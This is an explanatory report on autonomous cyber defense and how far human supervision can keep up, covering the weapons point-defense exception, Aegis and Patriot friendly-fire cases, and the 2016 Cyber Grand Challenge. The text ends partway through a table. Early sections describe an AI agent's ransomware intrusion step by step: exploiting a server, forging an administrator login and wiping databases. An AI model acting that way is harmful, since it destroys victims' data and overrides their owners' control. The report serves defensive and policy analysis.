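# Machine-speed autonomous cyber defense and the limits of human supervision

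## Cyber defense without a human decision: the basic ideas

Machine-speed cyber defense is defensive action on computer networks that software selects and carries out faster than a person could review it. The software may block traffic from one internet address, disable an employee's account, or disconnect a company's main database from everything else. This approach is appealing because some attacks do their damage within minutes, and a security analyst can need ten minutes or more to work out whether an alarm is real.

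Armed forces have faced a version of this problem for decades. Ships carry point defense, which is close-in defense against weapons already on their way. Systems such as Aegis and Phalanx can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves while a person supervises. Under the point-defense exception, US weapons policy treats such supervised systems more leniently than other autonomous weapons, provided they serve local defense against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Whether software that defends networks deserves the same treatment depends on what exactly it does, and to whose computers. So does the point at which an automatic response stops being defense and becomes an offensive act against somebody else's network.

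### One intrusion, stage by stage

In July 2026 Sysdig, a company that sells security products, described an attack it named JadePuffer. An AI agent (here, a language model that runs commands and picks its next step from the results) broke into a company's servers, encrypted part of a database and demanded a ransom. Sysdig reconstructed the attack from code the agent left behind. The case is a good example because the techniques were ordinary.

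The agent got in through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to Shivam's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, the server was open to the internet and had a known flaw that nobody had fixed. A defender can respond at this stage by patching, which means installing a corrected version of the software. Defenders have little time to do this. Microsoft puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw to a working attack on it at well below 24 hours, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). For flaws with public demonstration code showing how to exploit them, CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation the company observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Cyber reasoning systems, programs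 that find flaws and write the patches without human help, are an attempt to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

Once inside, the agent searched for passwords and keys and set up a channel to report to its operators' server every 30 minutes. A defender who spots this channel can block the infected machine from connecting to that server.

The agent then spread to another server, a step called lateral movement. That server held a production database and a configuration tool, and the agent used two old weaknesses there to forge a login and create an administrator account. Sources disagree about how it got the database password. Shivam says the password was among the data stolen from the Langflow server. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, said that a person had obtained the credentials in an earlier break-in and given them to the agent, according to Financial Express'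 *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*. At this stage, a defender can isolate the device, which is the usual form of containment, and disable the account.

Finally, after about eight minutes of testing whether it could break out of the database into the machine underneath, the agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records, deleted the originals and wiped entire databases. TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* reports that the agent never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have brought the records back. A defender who steps in at this point can only limit the loss and restore from backups.

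These moves can also disrupt legitimate work. Isolating a production database stops the intruder, but it also stops every customer order that depends on the database. This reduces availability, the degree to which a service still works at normal speed for its legitimate users. If the suspected intruder turns out to be an engineer running an unusual but harmless script, the alarm was a false positive, and the company has interrupted its own service without any benefit.

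### Whose computers

A defender could also have acted against the server that the JadePuffer agent reported to. If the victim's firewall refuses all traffic to that server, this is an internal response, because it directly affects only systems the defender owns or runs. If the victim's software logs in to the server and deletes the stolen files, this is an external response, because it changes, disables or enters a system the defender does not control. Entering or disabling such a system is also called hacking back.

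Whether a defensive action is internal or external depends on where it takes effect, and has little to do with how drastic it is. Shutting down your own payroll system for a day is internal, though it may be very expensive, and deleting one file on a stranger's machine is external even if nobody notices.

Location matters because of attribution, which means establishing which person, organization or state is responsible for an attack. Attackers often work from rented or hijacked machines, so the server at the other end may belong to a hosting company or to another victim. A mistaken internal response harms the party that chose to run the software, whereas a mistaken external response harms someone who had no part in that choice and may reasonably regard the response as an attack. The worry about offensive acts is therefore mostly about external responses, though not all of these are offensive,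 since the server's owner might have consented, for example.

### Three things that supervision can mean

Discussions of autonomy usually sort systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the specific action. For example, the software proposes to isolate a laptop, and an analyst approves it. With a human on the loop, the software isolates the laptop by itself while the analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. US weapons policy calls this arrangement "operator-supervised". With a human out of the loop, the software acts and nobody can step in.

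These labels leave out the limits people set in advance, which are an important form of control in cyber defense. A company might let its software isolate laptops but never the servers that run a hospital ward, and never more than twenty machines in an hour. Nobody approves the individual action, and possibly nobody is watching at three in the morning, but human decisions still limit what the software may do.

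Saying that "a person supervises the system" can mean that the person approves each action, watches the system and can stop it, or sets limits on it beforehand. Approving each action lets the person catch individual mistakes but delays every action, including urgent ones. Limits set beforehand work at any speed, but they prevent only mistakes that somebody foresaw.

Having a person watch the software doesn't slow the defense, but it protects people only if the watcher can notice a mistake and still do something about it. When software finishes an action in a second, the watcher in practice can't stop it and can only try to undo it. The value of watching then depends on whether the action can be undone. If the software disconnects an employee's laptop because of a false positive, an analyst who turns up ten minutes later can reconnect it, and the employee has lost ten minutes. If the software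 wipes a stranger's server, an analyst who turns up ten minutes later can't repair the damage, so watching provides almost no supervision.

### How fast attacks move

The standard historical example is the Slammer worm. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human direction. Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software by trying internet addresses at random, starting slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. At the initial rate, the number of infected machines would double about seven times a minute, growing by a factor of roughly 130. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took 37 minutes to double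 once. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes, largely because its own traffic had clogged the networks.

Slammer carried no destructive code; it did harm by flooding networks with traffic. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that human response had been ineffective. It probably could not have worked, because by the time an analyst had spent ten minutes on the first alarm, the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

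Most intruders today work through one organization at a time, unlike worms, and nearly all the figures on their speed come from companies that sell defenses against them. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. For criminal groups in 2025 it averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The two figures often appear together in headlines, but the average is more than sixty times the fastest time. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion from the same data, theft began within four minutes of entry.

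Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, analyzed more than 750 cases. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before, according to the announcement carried in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand a break-in over to a second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, so the 22-second figure reflects how the groups work together and is a poor measure of how quickly attackers move through a network.

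For AI, the evidence is thinner and consists mostly of single incidents. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an Amazon cloud customer's account on November 28, 2025. When the JadePuffer agent's new administrator login failed, the agent found and fixed the bug in its own code and got in after 31 seconds. Microsoft (2026) claims that AI has compressed the whole security cycle "from days to minutes". Yet the same report acknowledges that people still steer the decisive steps in most of the campaigns it observed, as IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen* (2026) points out. Two AI models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did take over a complete simulated company network in a 32-step attack, but Help Net Security notes that the network had no defenders. In the JadePuffer attack, a person chose the target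 and set up the servers. Fully autonomous attacks appear to have begun, but they do not yet seem to account for most network intrusions.

### How fast people answer

In a large organization, alerts go to a security operations center. First-tier analysts sort them, second-tier analysts investigate those that look serious, and a third tier hunts for intruders who triggered no alert, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

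There is little good data on how long analysts take to sort and investigate alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the cost of AI in these centers, found no standard way to measure analyst effort and based its figure of ten minutes for a low-severity alert on practitioners' experience. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives 1 to 5 minutes as the typical window for an alert. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts a full investigation of one high-severity alert at 10 to 20 minutes, based on a questionnaire answered by ten practitioners at a single company. Times logged over a longer period are available only outside security. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports that at Adobe's e-commerce operation, engineers averaged 18.4 minutes to triage an operations alert over twelve weeks and support staff averaged 33.2, while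 an AI agent took 2.3. These alerts were about malfunctions, with no adversary trying to hide, but the human times are in the same range as the practitioners' estimates.

We can compare the attacker's and defender's timelines under the assumptions most favorable to the defender: the detector picks up the entry itself, an analyst is free at that instant, and isolating a machine takes no time. For the detector's delay, we use the 2.3 seconds that *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) measured on an artificial stream of events. Almost all of that time was spent waiting for the 25 events that trigger an alert.

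| Time after entry | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The alert reaches an analyst | *SENTINEL-RL*, synthetic test |
| 27 seconds | The fastest intruder reaches a second machine | CrowdStrike, vendor, one case |
| 3 minutes | An AI system finishes investigating | Li and colleagues, average on test cases |
| 4 minutes | Data theft begins | Salivio, vendor data, one case |
| 8 minutes | The intruder has administrator rights | Brucato and Clark, vendor, one case |
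| 10–20 minutes | The analyst finishes investigating | Li and colleagues, practitioners' estimates |
| 29 minutes | The average criminal intruder reaches a second machine | CrowdStrike, vendor average |
| 72 minutes | The fastest quarter of intrusions reach data theft | KBI.Media, vendor cases |

An analyst beats the average intruder with 9 to 19 minutes to spare, so requiring a person's approval does not meaningfully weaken the defense. An analyst who takes only a quick look of 1 to 5 minutes could even beat the eight-minute attack.

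But the free analyst is a generous assumption. The company that Li and colleagues studied gets hundreds of high-priority alerts a day. Three hundred of them at 15 minutes each make 75 hours of work, which would keep more than nine people busy through full eight-hour shifts. If an alert waits 20 minutes in that queue, the average intruder has already moved on before the analyst decides. (Slammer, remember, arrived early on a Saturday morning.)

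Neither a person nor the AI system can investigate an alert fast enough to stop the 27-second intruder. The AI system needed about three minutes and got 7.8% of its test cases wrong. Only a rule that isolates the machine on the alert alone is quick enough. But the investigation also filters out false positives, so a defender who skips it will isolate many machines that were not compromised.

For some intrusions, the speed of approval does not matter. In the 2025 cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, largely because of long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Software that isolates a machine within a second of an alert cannot stop an intruder who never triggers one. The best candidates for an automatic response are attacks that are both fast and easy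 to notice. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos described JadePuffer to TechTarget as "noisy, but fast". The agent repeatedly failed and tried again, and each failure gave detectors a chance to catch it.

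## Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot: the exception for point defense and its record

A missile attack on a warship, like a network intrusion that reaches a second machine in 27 seconds, can be over before a person has looked into the alarm. Navies addressed this problem decades ago by letting software fire. The American systems discussed most often are Phalanx, a gun that protects the ship it is mounted on; Aegis, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles and can defend a whole group of ships; and Patriot, the Army's ground-based missile battery. Only Phalanx is point defense in the narrow sense, since the other two can hit aircraft tens of kilometers away. Many aircraft at that distance are friendly or civilian, so correct identification matters a lot.

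### From detection to firing

All three systems follow similar steps. A radar detects an object and follows it long enough to compute its course, speed and altitude, which together make up a "track". Software compares the track with stored criteria and classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a missile. Aegis and Patriot can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the system sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off. The software then ranks the threats, largely by how soon each one could hit, assigns a weapon to the most urgent, fires, and checks whether the target is still flying.

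Phalanx does all of this in one mount, with its own radars and a 20-millimeter gun that fires up to 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks the outgoing rounds as well as the target, so the software can correct its aim during the burst. Its criteria are crude. It checks roughly whether the object is approaching, whether its speed falls within set limits, and whether it could hit the ship. It does not send an IFF query. In manual mode, Phalanx tracks the target and recommends firing, and a sailor presses the button. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets the criteria unless a sailor orders it to hold fire.

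On an Aegis ship, the crew writes the criteria in advance as rules called doctrine statements. The rules can be narrow, for example covering only objects below a certain altitude, above a certain speed and coming from a certain direction. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the US policy on autonomous weapons, describes four settings in *Army of None* (2018). In three, a person must act before the ship launches a missile. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship launches at anything that fits the rules unless somebody stops it.

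A Patriot crew works in a truck-mounted control station, where software sorts tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery. In semi-automatic mode, the crew orders each launch. In automatic mode, meant mainly for ballistic missiles, the battery launches unless the crew intervenes.

So a switch can change whether a weapon has a human in the loop or on the loop, and the weapon's autonomy depends partly on what its owner allows. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) makes this point about newer weapons. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and attack targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call.

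### The time available

Many anti-ship missiles fly only a few meters above the waves, because a ship's radar cannot see past the horizon. The distance at which the antenna and the missile come into line of sight is roughly

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometers, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in meters. (The factor 4.12 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly around the curve of the earth.) With an antenna 16 meters up and a missile at 4 meters, d is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 24.7 kilometers.

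The defender can't use all of that distance. Suppose that a gun like Phalanx starts to hit at about 1.5 kilometers, and that on a bad day the waves hide the missile from the radar until it is 10 kilometers away. For two typical speeds, this gives:

| Stretch of the flight | Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | Supersonic missile, 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to impact | 82 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Horizon to gun range | 77 seconds | 33 seconds |
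| 10 kilometers to gun range | 28 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Gun range to impact | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

Even these figures overstate the time available, since the radar needs some of it to confirm the track. Destroying the missile farther out leaves less time. An interceptor flying at 1,000 meters per second needs 10 seconds to meet a supersonic missile at 10 kilometers, and the missile covers 7 kilometers in that time. The ship must therefore launch when the missile is 17 kilometers away, 11 seconds after it comes over the horizon.

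A person can press a button in 11 seconds, or even in 2, but can't investigate in that time. The table assumes a single missile. If eight subsonic missiles arrive together, one operator has less than ten seconds for each before the first comes into gun range.

Waiting can be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the ship's Phalanx had been in standby. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile, according to CNN. A subsonic missile covers that distance in about five seconds.

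### The exception, clause by clause

The Department of Defense sets US policy on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version in 2023. Both versions define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The exception, which dates from the 2012 version, lifts this requirement for certain supervised defensive systems. Neither version applies to cyber capabilities, and in 2026 the White House ordered another update.

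| Element | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised", with almost the same definition |
| Targets | Any target except humans | Materiel targets |
| Kind of attack | Attempted time-critical or saturation attacks | The same, for crewed platforms and staffed installations |
| Installations | Static defense of manned installations | Static defense of installations with personnel; the weapon may stand elsewhere and work through a network |
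| Ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard | Onboard defense | Onboard defense, networked defense, or both |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Covered when operationally deployed |

*Operator supervision* means that the weapon is designed so the operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon malfunctions. Taken literally, this requires that a sailor be able to notice a mistake while the track is still approaching, because one who notices it only when the gun opens fire has no realistic chance of stopping the first burst. Neither text specifies how many seconds of warning an operator needs.

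Neither "any target except humans" nor its seemingly stricter replacement, *materiel targets* (equipment), appears to keep an automatic weapon from engaging a crewed fighter jet, which is equipment with a person inside. This is awkward because most of the people these systems have killed by mistake were in aircraft.

*Local defense* limits the exception by what the weapon is protecting. In 2012 the weapon had to be defending a manned installation or be aboard the manned platform it defended. The 2023 text allows networked defense, so a weapon in one place can protect a ship or base in another. This makes military sense because a battery down the coast may have the better shot. But it also broadens the meaning of "local", and no definition limits how broadly the word can be read.

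The exception covers *time-critical or saturation attacks* because they leave too little time for a person to decide or involve too many targets for people to handle. The glossaries define neither term. The new clause on uncrewed vehicles and vessels omits this condition and the words "local defense". It requires only operator supervision and materiel targets. An autonomous boat with nobody aboard can therefore qualify for the exception against an attack that is neither fast nor numerous, even though waiting by mistake would lose a boat but no lives.

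Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the update, described the 2023 changes as "clarifications and refinements", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. That seems fair for most of the directive, but it understates the change to the point defense exception, which now covers more weapons, used to defend more things in more places.

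The exception excuses a weapon only from the senior review. The weapon must still go through the ordinary approval process for buying weapons, and its design must still allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The requirements for realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review also still apply. The 2023 text adds that officials should document why the weapon qualifies for the exception, both before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside the exempt categories without getting senior approval.

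Some people in the military have thought the policy stricter than it is. In 2021 a colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone defenses said that department policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. Gregory Allen replied in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that no such requirement exists, and that the directive expressly exempts the uses the colonel thought forbidden from senior review. Weapons that do need senior review aren't banned either. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, describes the review as a layer of scrutiny added to the usual ones, and found no evidence that any weapon had yet gone through it.

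The remaining duty, to ensure an "appropriate" level of human judgment, is weak because nobody has formally defined that level, as Just Security notes. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from torpedoes to drones, but it gives little guidance to a Phalanx operator with 12 seconds to act.

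### How advocates of limits treat these systems

One might expect campaigners against autonomous weapons to reject the exception. Mostly they don't. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a critique written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, attacks the directive for its vague terms and for letting officials waive the senior review in urgent cases. Yet it concedes that the exception for local defense "may be legitimate". (It wrongly describes the exempted weapons as semi-autonomous. They are fully autonomous weapons under supervision, which makes the concession larger than it looks.)

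The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), counts close-in guns as autonomous weapons, along with the active protection systems that shoot at projectiles approaching a vehicle. It distinguishes them by how militaries use them. The targets are objects such as missiles, most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, many are fixed in place, and a person who can intervene nearly always supervises them. The ICRC wants a treaty that makes such practices legally binding. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use.

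The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks governments to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, warships and military radars. This is the paper's most useful argument for judging the exception. A missile remains a military target, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry families by the afternoon, and a sensor that recognizes the bus can't tell the difference. A weapon that attacks only objects that are military by nature is therefore less likely to hit something that has become civilian by the time of the strike.

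The rule guards against a target changing its status, but not against the crew or the software misidentifying it from the start, as happened in all of the worst failures of Aegis and Patriot.

### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

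The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the launch; the software did not make the decision. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), found that he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. That is almost three times as long as a subsonic sea-skimming missile takes to get from the horizon to gun range.

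The ship's recorded data correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew reported an F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still pointed at the airport. Others called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up toward the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role in the incident. The crew expected an attack and knew about the attack on the Stark fourteen months earlier.

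The crew misread correct data, but the ship's displays made that data hard to read. The large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to read it off a small display and work out whether the numbers were rising, in the middle of a gun battle. Fogarty recommended changing the displays. Some people did judge the aircraft correctly. Commander David Carlson, whose frigate USS Sides was nearby, later wrote that he had considered it no threat.

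The case is strong evidence against the idea that a person in the loop is enough to prevent a catastrophe. It also hints at something less obvious. An automatic rule written narrowly for sea-skimming missiles would not have matched an airliner thousands of meters up. Rogers had wide discretion and a few minutes, and a narrow rule might well have been safer for the passengers. (A broad rule could have been just as deadly, or worse.)

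### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), the software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many types in use around the world. The battery's crew sent an IFF query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery was also cut off from the wider network that might have identified the aircraft. With about a minute to act, its crew accepted the software's classification and fired in self-defense.

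The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but a crew can't wait if the symbol is correct.

On April 2 another Patriot unit killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the software reported a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the officer in charge ordered the unit to bring its launchers from standby to ready, without intending to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. Everyone involved was supervising the system, but nobody knew that readying the launchers would cause a launch. Between the two shootings, a US F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a hostile radar had fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

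The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot did well against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight of them with confirmed success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same campaign, more than 4,500 for each of those missiles.

When friendly flights so far outnumber missiles, even very accurate software produces dangerous false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the software correctly flags all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. A crew that fired at every alarm would shoot down about four friendly aircraft, even though the software identifies 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.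 The board found that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war they faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Phalanx errors have killed fewer people. In October 1989, during an exercise, the Phalanx of USS El Paso fired again at a target drone that was already falling, hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett fired at the chaff, and four rounds struck the Missouri, according to a later Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War. They injured nobody. This was partly luck, but a gun with a range of a couple of kilometers also endangers fewer bystanders.

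### What a supervisor can do in seconds

After the 2003 shootings the Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, to find out what had gone wrong with the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he describes two failures that made each other worse. The Army had automated one function after another without working out what the operator would then do. It had then trained crews in routine drills, as if supervising an automatic system were easier than running a manual one. Hawley thinks it is harder, because a supervisor must know the system well enough to recognize the rare moment when it is wrong, after hours in which it has been right or nothing has happened. In his view, an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if policy classifies it differently.

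People tend to accept what a machine reports and stop looking for evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it about 40% of the time, although the instruments showed it plainly. Students without an aid missed about 3%.

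Researchers disagree about how far training can fix this. Hawley puts much of his hope in it, but he means years of practice with a particular weapon and its known faults. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The two views are closer than they sound, because much of the research covers people working with an unfamiliar aid for an hour or so. But the review is still a good reason not to rest the whole safety case on an alert operator.

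Together with the earlier table, these cases give a rough idea of what a supervisor can do in the time available. In two to ten seconds, a supervisor can act on something they already know, for example by holding fire because a friendly helicopter is returning on that bearing. In half a minute to a minute, they can check a fact or two if they have a source independent of the weapon's own software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the minute but no such source. In several minutes, a supervisor can question the classification itself, though the Vincennes case shows that people under fire may use the time to talk themselves into a mistake.

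Most of the useful human judgment therefore comes before the attack, when people decide which mode to use and when to leave it, how narrow the criteria are, and which aircraft may fly nearby. On the US side, the broad criteria, missing network link and unsuitable training that contributed to the Tornado's loss all came from earlier decisions by people who had much more than a minute to think.

### When the exception is defensible

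The rationale for the exception and the record of these systems suggest six conditions. The directive states some of them and seems to assume others.

1. **A person's approval would come too late.** The attack must be too fast or too large for case-by-case decisions. Convenience and a shortage of staff don't meet this condition, and the 2023 clause on uncrewed vehicles doesn't ask for it.

2. **Harmless things rarely look like the target.** Few innocent objects skim the waves toward a warship at 300 meters per second. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles failed this condition, because a jet coming in to land could meet them.

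3. **Few friends or bystanders are within reach.** Accuracy alone can't make up for 4,500 friendly flights per missile. Either the weapon's reach is short, or somebody keeps others out of the area, or the weapon has a dependable way to recognize them.

4. **Holding fire would probably cost more than a false shot.** For a crewed ship and a gun firing over empty sea, this is clear. It is much less clear when the target might be an aircraft with people inside, or when the thing under protection is an empty boat.

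5. **The automatic mode has limits in time and place.** A crew that switches it on for an expected attack, and off afterward, exposes fewer bystanders than one that leaves it running. Everyone must also know which mode the weapon is in, as the death of Lieutenant White showed.

6. **The supervisor can really intervene.** This takes training in how the software fails, information that doesn't come from the same software, and a way to stop the weapon before the harm is done. After the launch, a veto helps only if the crew can still destroy or divert the missile in flight.

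## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge: machines that patched running services

On August 4, 2016, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven cyber reasoning systems each ran a set of network services, tried to repair the flaws in them, and attacked the same services on the other six systems. Nobody could intervene during the contest, whereas a Phalanx operator can order the gun to hold fire. The systems' builders watched from couches near the stage. According to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), an air gap separated them from the machines, so they could not send help over a network.

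The contest had started with 104 teams, and a qualifying round in 2015 picked the seven finalists. According to the archive in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final ran for 96 rounds over nine hours and 12 minutes, an average of just under six minutes each. (Some accounts give 95 rounds, probably because the first was number 0.) Each system had 64 powerful servers. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to DARPA (2016).

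The format was capture the flag, a game in which hackers prove a break-in by producing a secret from an opponent's computer. In this contest, a system could prove a break-in either by crashing an opponent's program in a way that showed control over what the program did next, or by reading four bytes from a secret page of memory. The organizers launched the attacks for each system, up to ten times a round against each opponent's copy of a service.

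The services were 82 small programs written for DARPA's contest, each with a deliberate flaw. About 15 ran at a time. The systems received them only as compiled instructions for a processor, without the source code that programmers write.

### Finding the flaws

All seven systems used fuzzing, which runs a program repeatedly with random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. A crash often means the input made the program access memory it shouldn't, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Good fuzzers also detect when an input reaches a new part of the program, and they keep altering that input to get further.

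The third-placed team, Shellphish (2016), used two examples in its slides at a hacking conference that week to show what fuzzing can and can't do. If a program asks for a number and reveals something only when the number is between 10 and 99, random guesses soon find one that works. If the number must instead be at least 10 and have a square of 152,399,025, only one number works, and random guesses will almost never hit it.

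Symbolic execution can solve the harder case. It treats the input as an unknown, *x*, and works out the conditions *x* must meet for the program to reach a given point. In the example, these are x ≥ 10 and x² = 152,399,025. A program called a constraint solver then finds x = 12,345. But every yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of paths to examine, so thirty in a row can produce 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion.

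Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. The fuzzer explored the program using little computation. Symbolic execution followed only the paths the fuzzer had marked as interesting and solved for an input that would take an untried branch, and the fuzzer continued from there. The winning system, Mayhem, also combined the two methods. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. David Brumley co-founded ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem. The split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, which often got the fuzzer to the right part of the program.

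Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, reports that Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced working attacks for only 15. Part of the reason was a stray line of code that made the system skip every service made up of several programs.

### Writing and choosing patches

The 2016 systems patched programs using techniques their builders had coded in advance, as language models that write patches came later. Some patches added general protections to a program, whether or not anyone had found a flaw. Others added a safety check at the place where the system had found a flaw.

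One of Mechanical Phish's hardening patches made a common attack harder without removing the flaw it exploited. When a program calls a function, it stores the address it must return to afterward. The attack sends more data than the program has room for, so that the excess overwrites this address and sends the program wherever the attacker wants. The patch scrambled each stored address with a random number and unscrambled it just before use. An attacker who overwrote the address without knowing the number would usually crash the program, interrupting the service but not gaining control of it. Mechanical Phish relied on hardening in the final because its builders had not finished their targeted patches.

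Added protections make a program slower or larger. Shellphish offset the slowdown by optimizing inefficient code in the original programs, and many of its patches added no overhead overall. The organizers had also padded each program with an unneeded PDF document and a calculation on it, so a team that removed both had room for heavy protections, though such easy savings are rare in real software.

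Each system then had to decide whether to install its patches. Mayhem generated its own tests for each program and used them to check that a patched version still worked at an acceptable speed. If the patch added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it predicted an attack. Mechanical Phish more simply patched almost everything once, early on, and restored the original if the service's measured performance fell below a threshold.

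### The scoring formula

For every service in every round, a system earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

and its final score was the sum of all these. Accounts of the individual factors conflict. An independent analysis of DARPA's data, *The Only Winning Move* (2016), complains that the event's own broadcast displayed two contradictory formulas. The most reliable source is Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, because they designed the scoring.

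| Factor | Range in the final | How the organizers set it |
|---|---|---|
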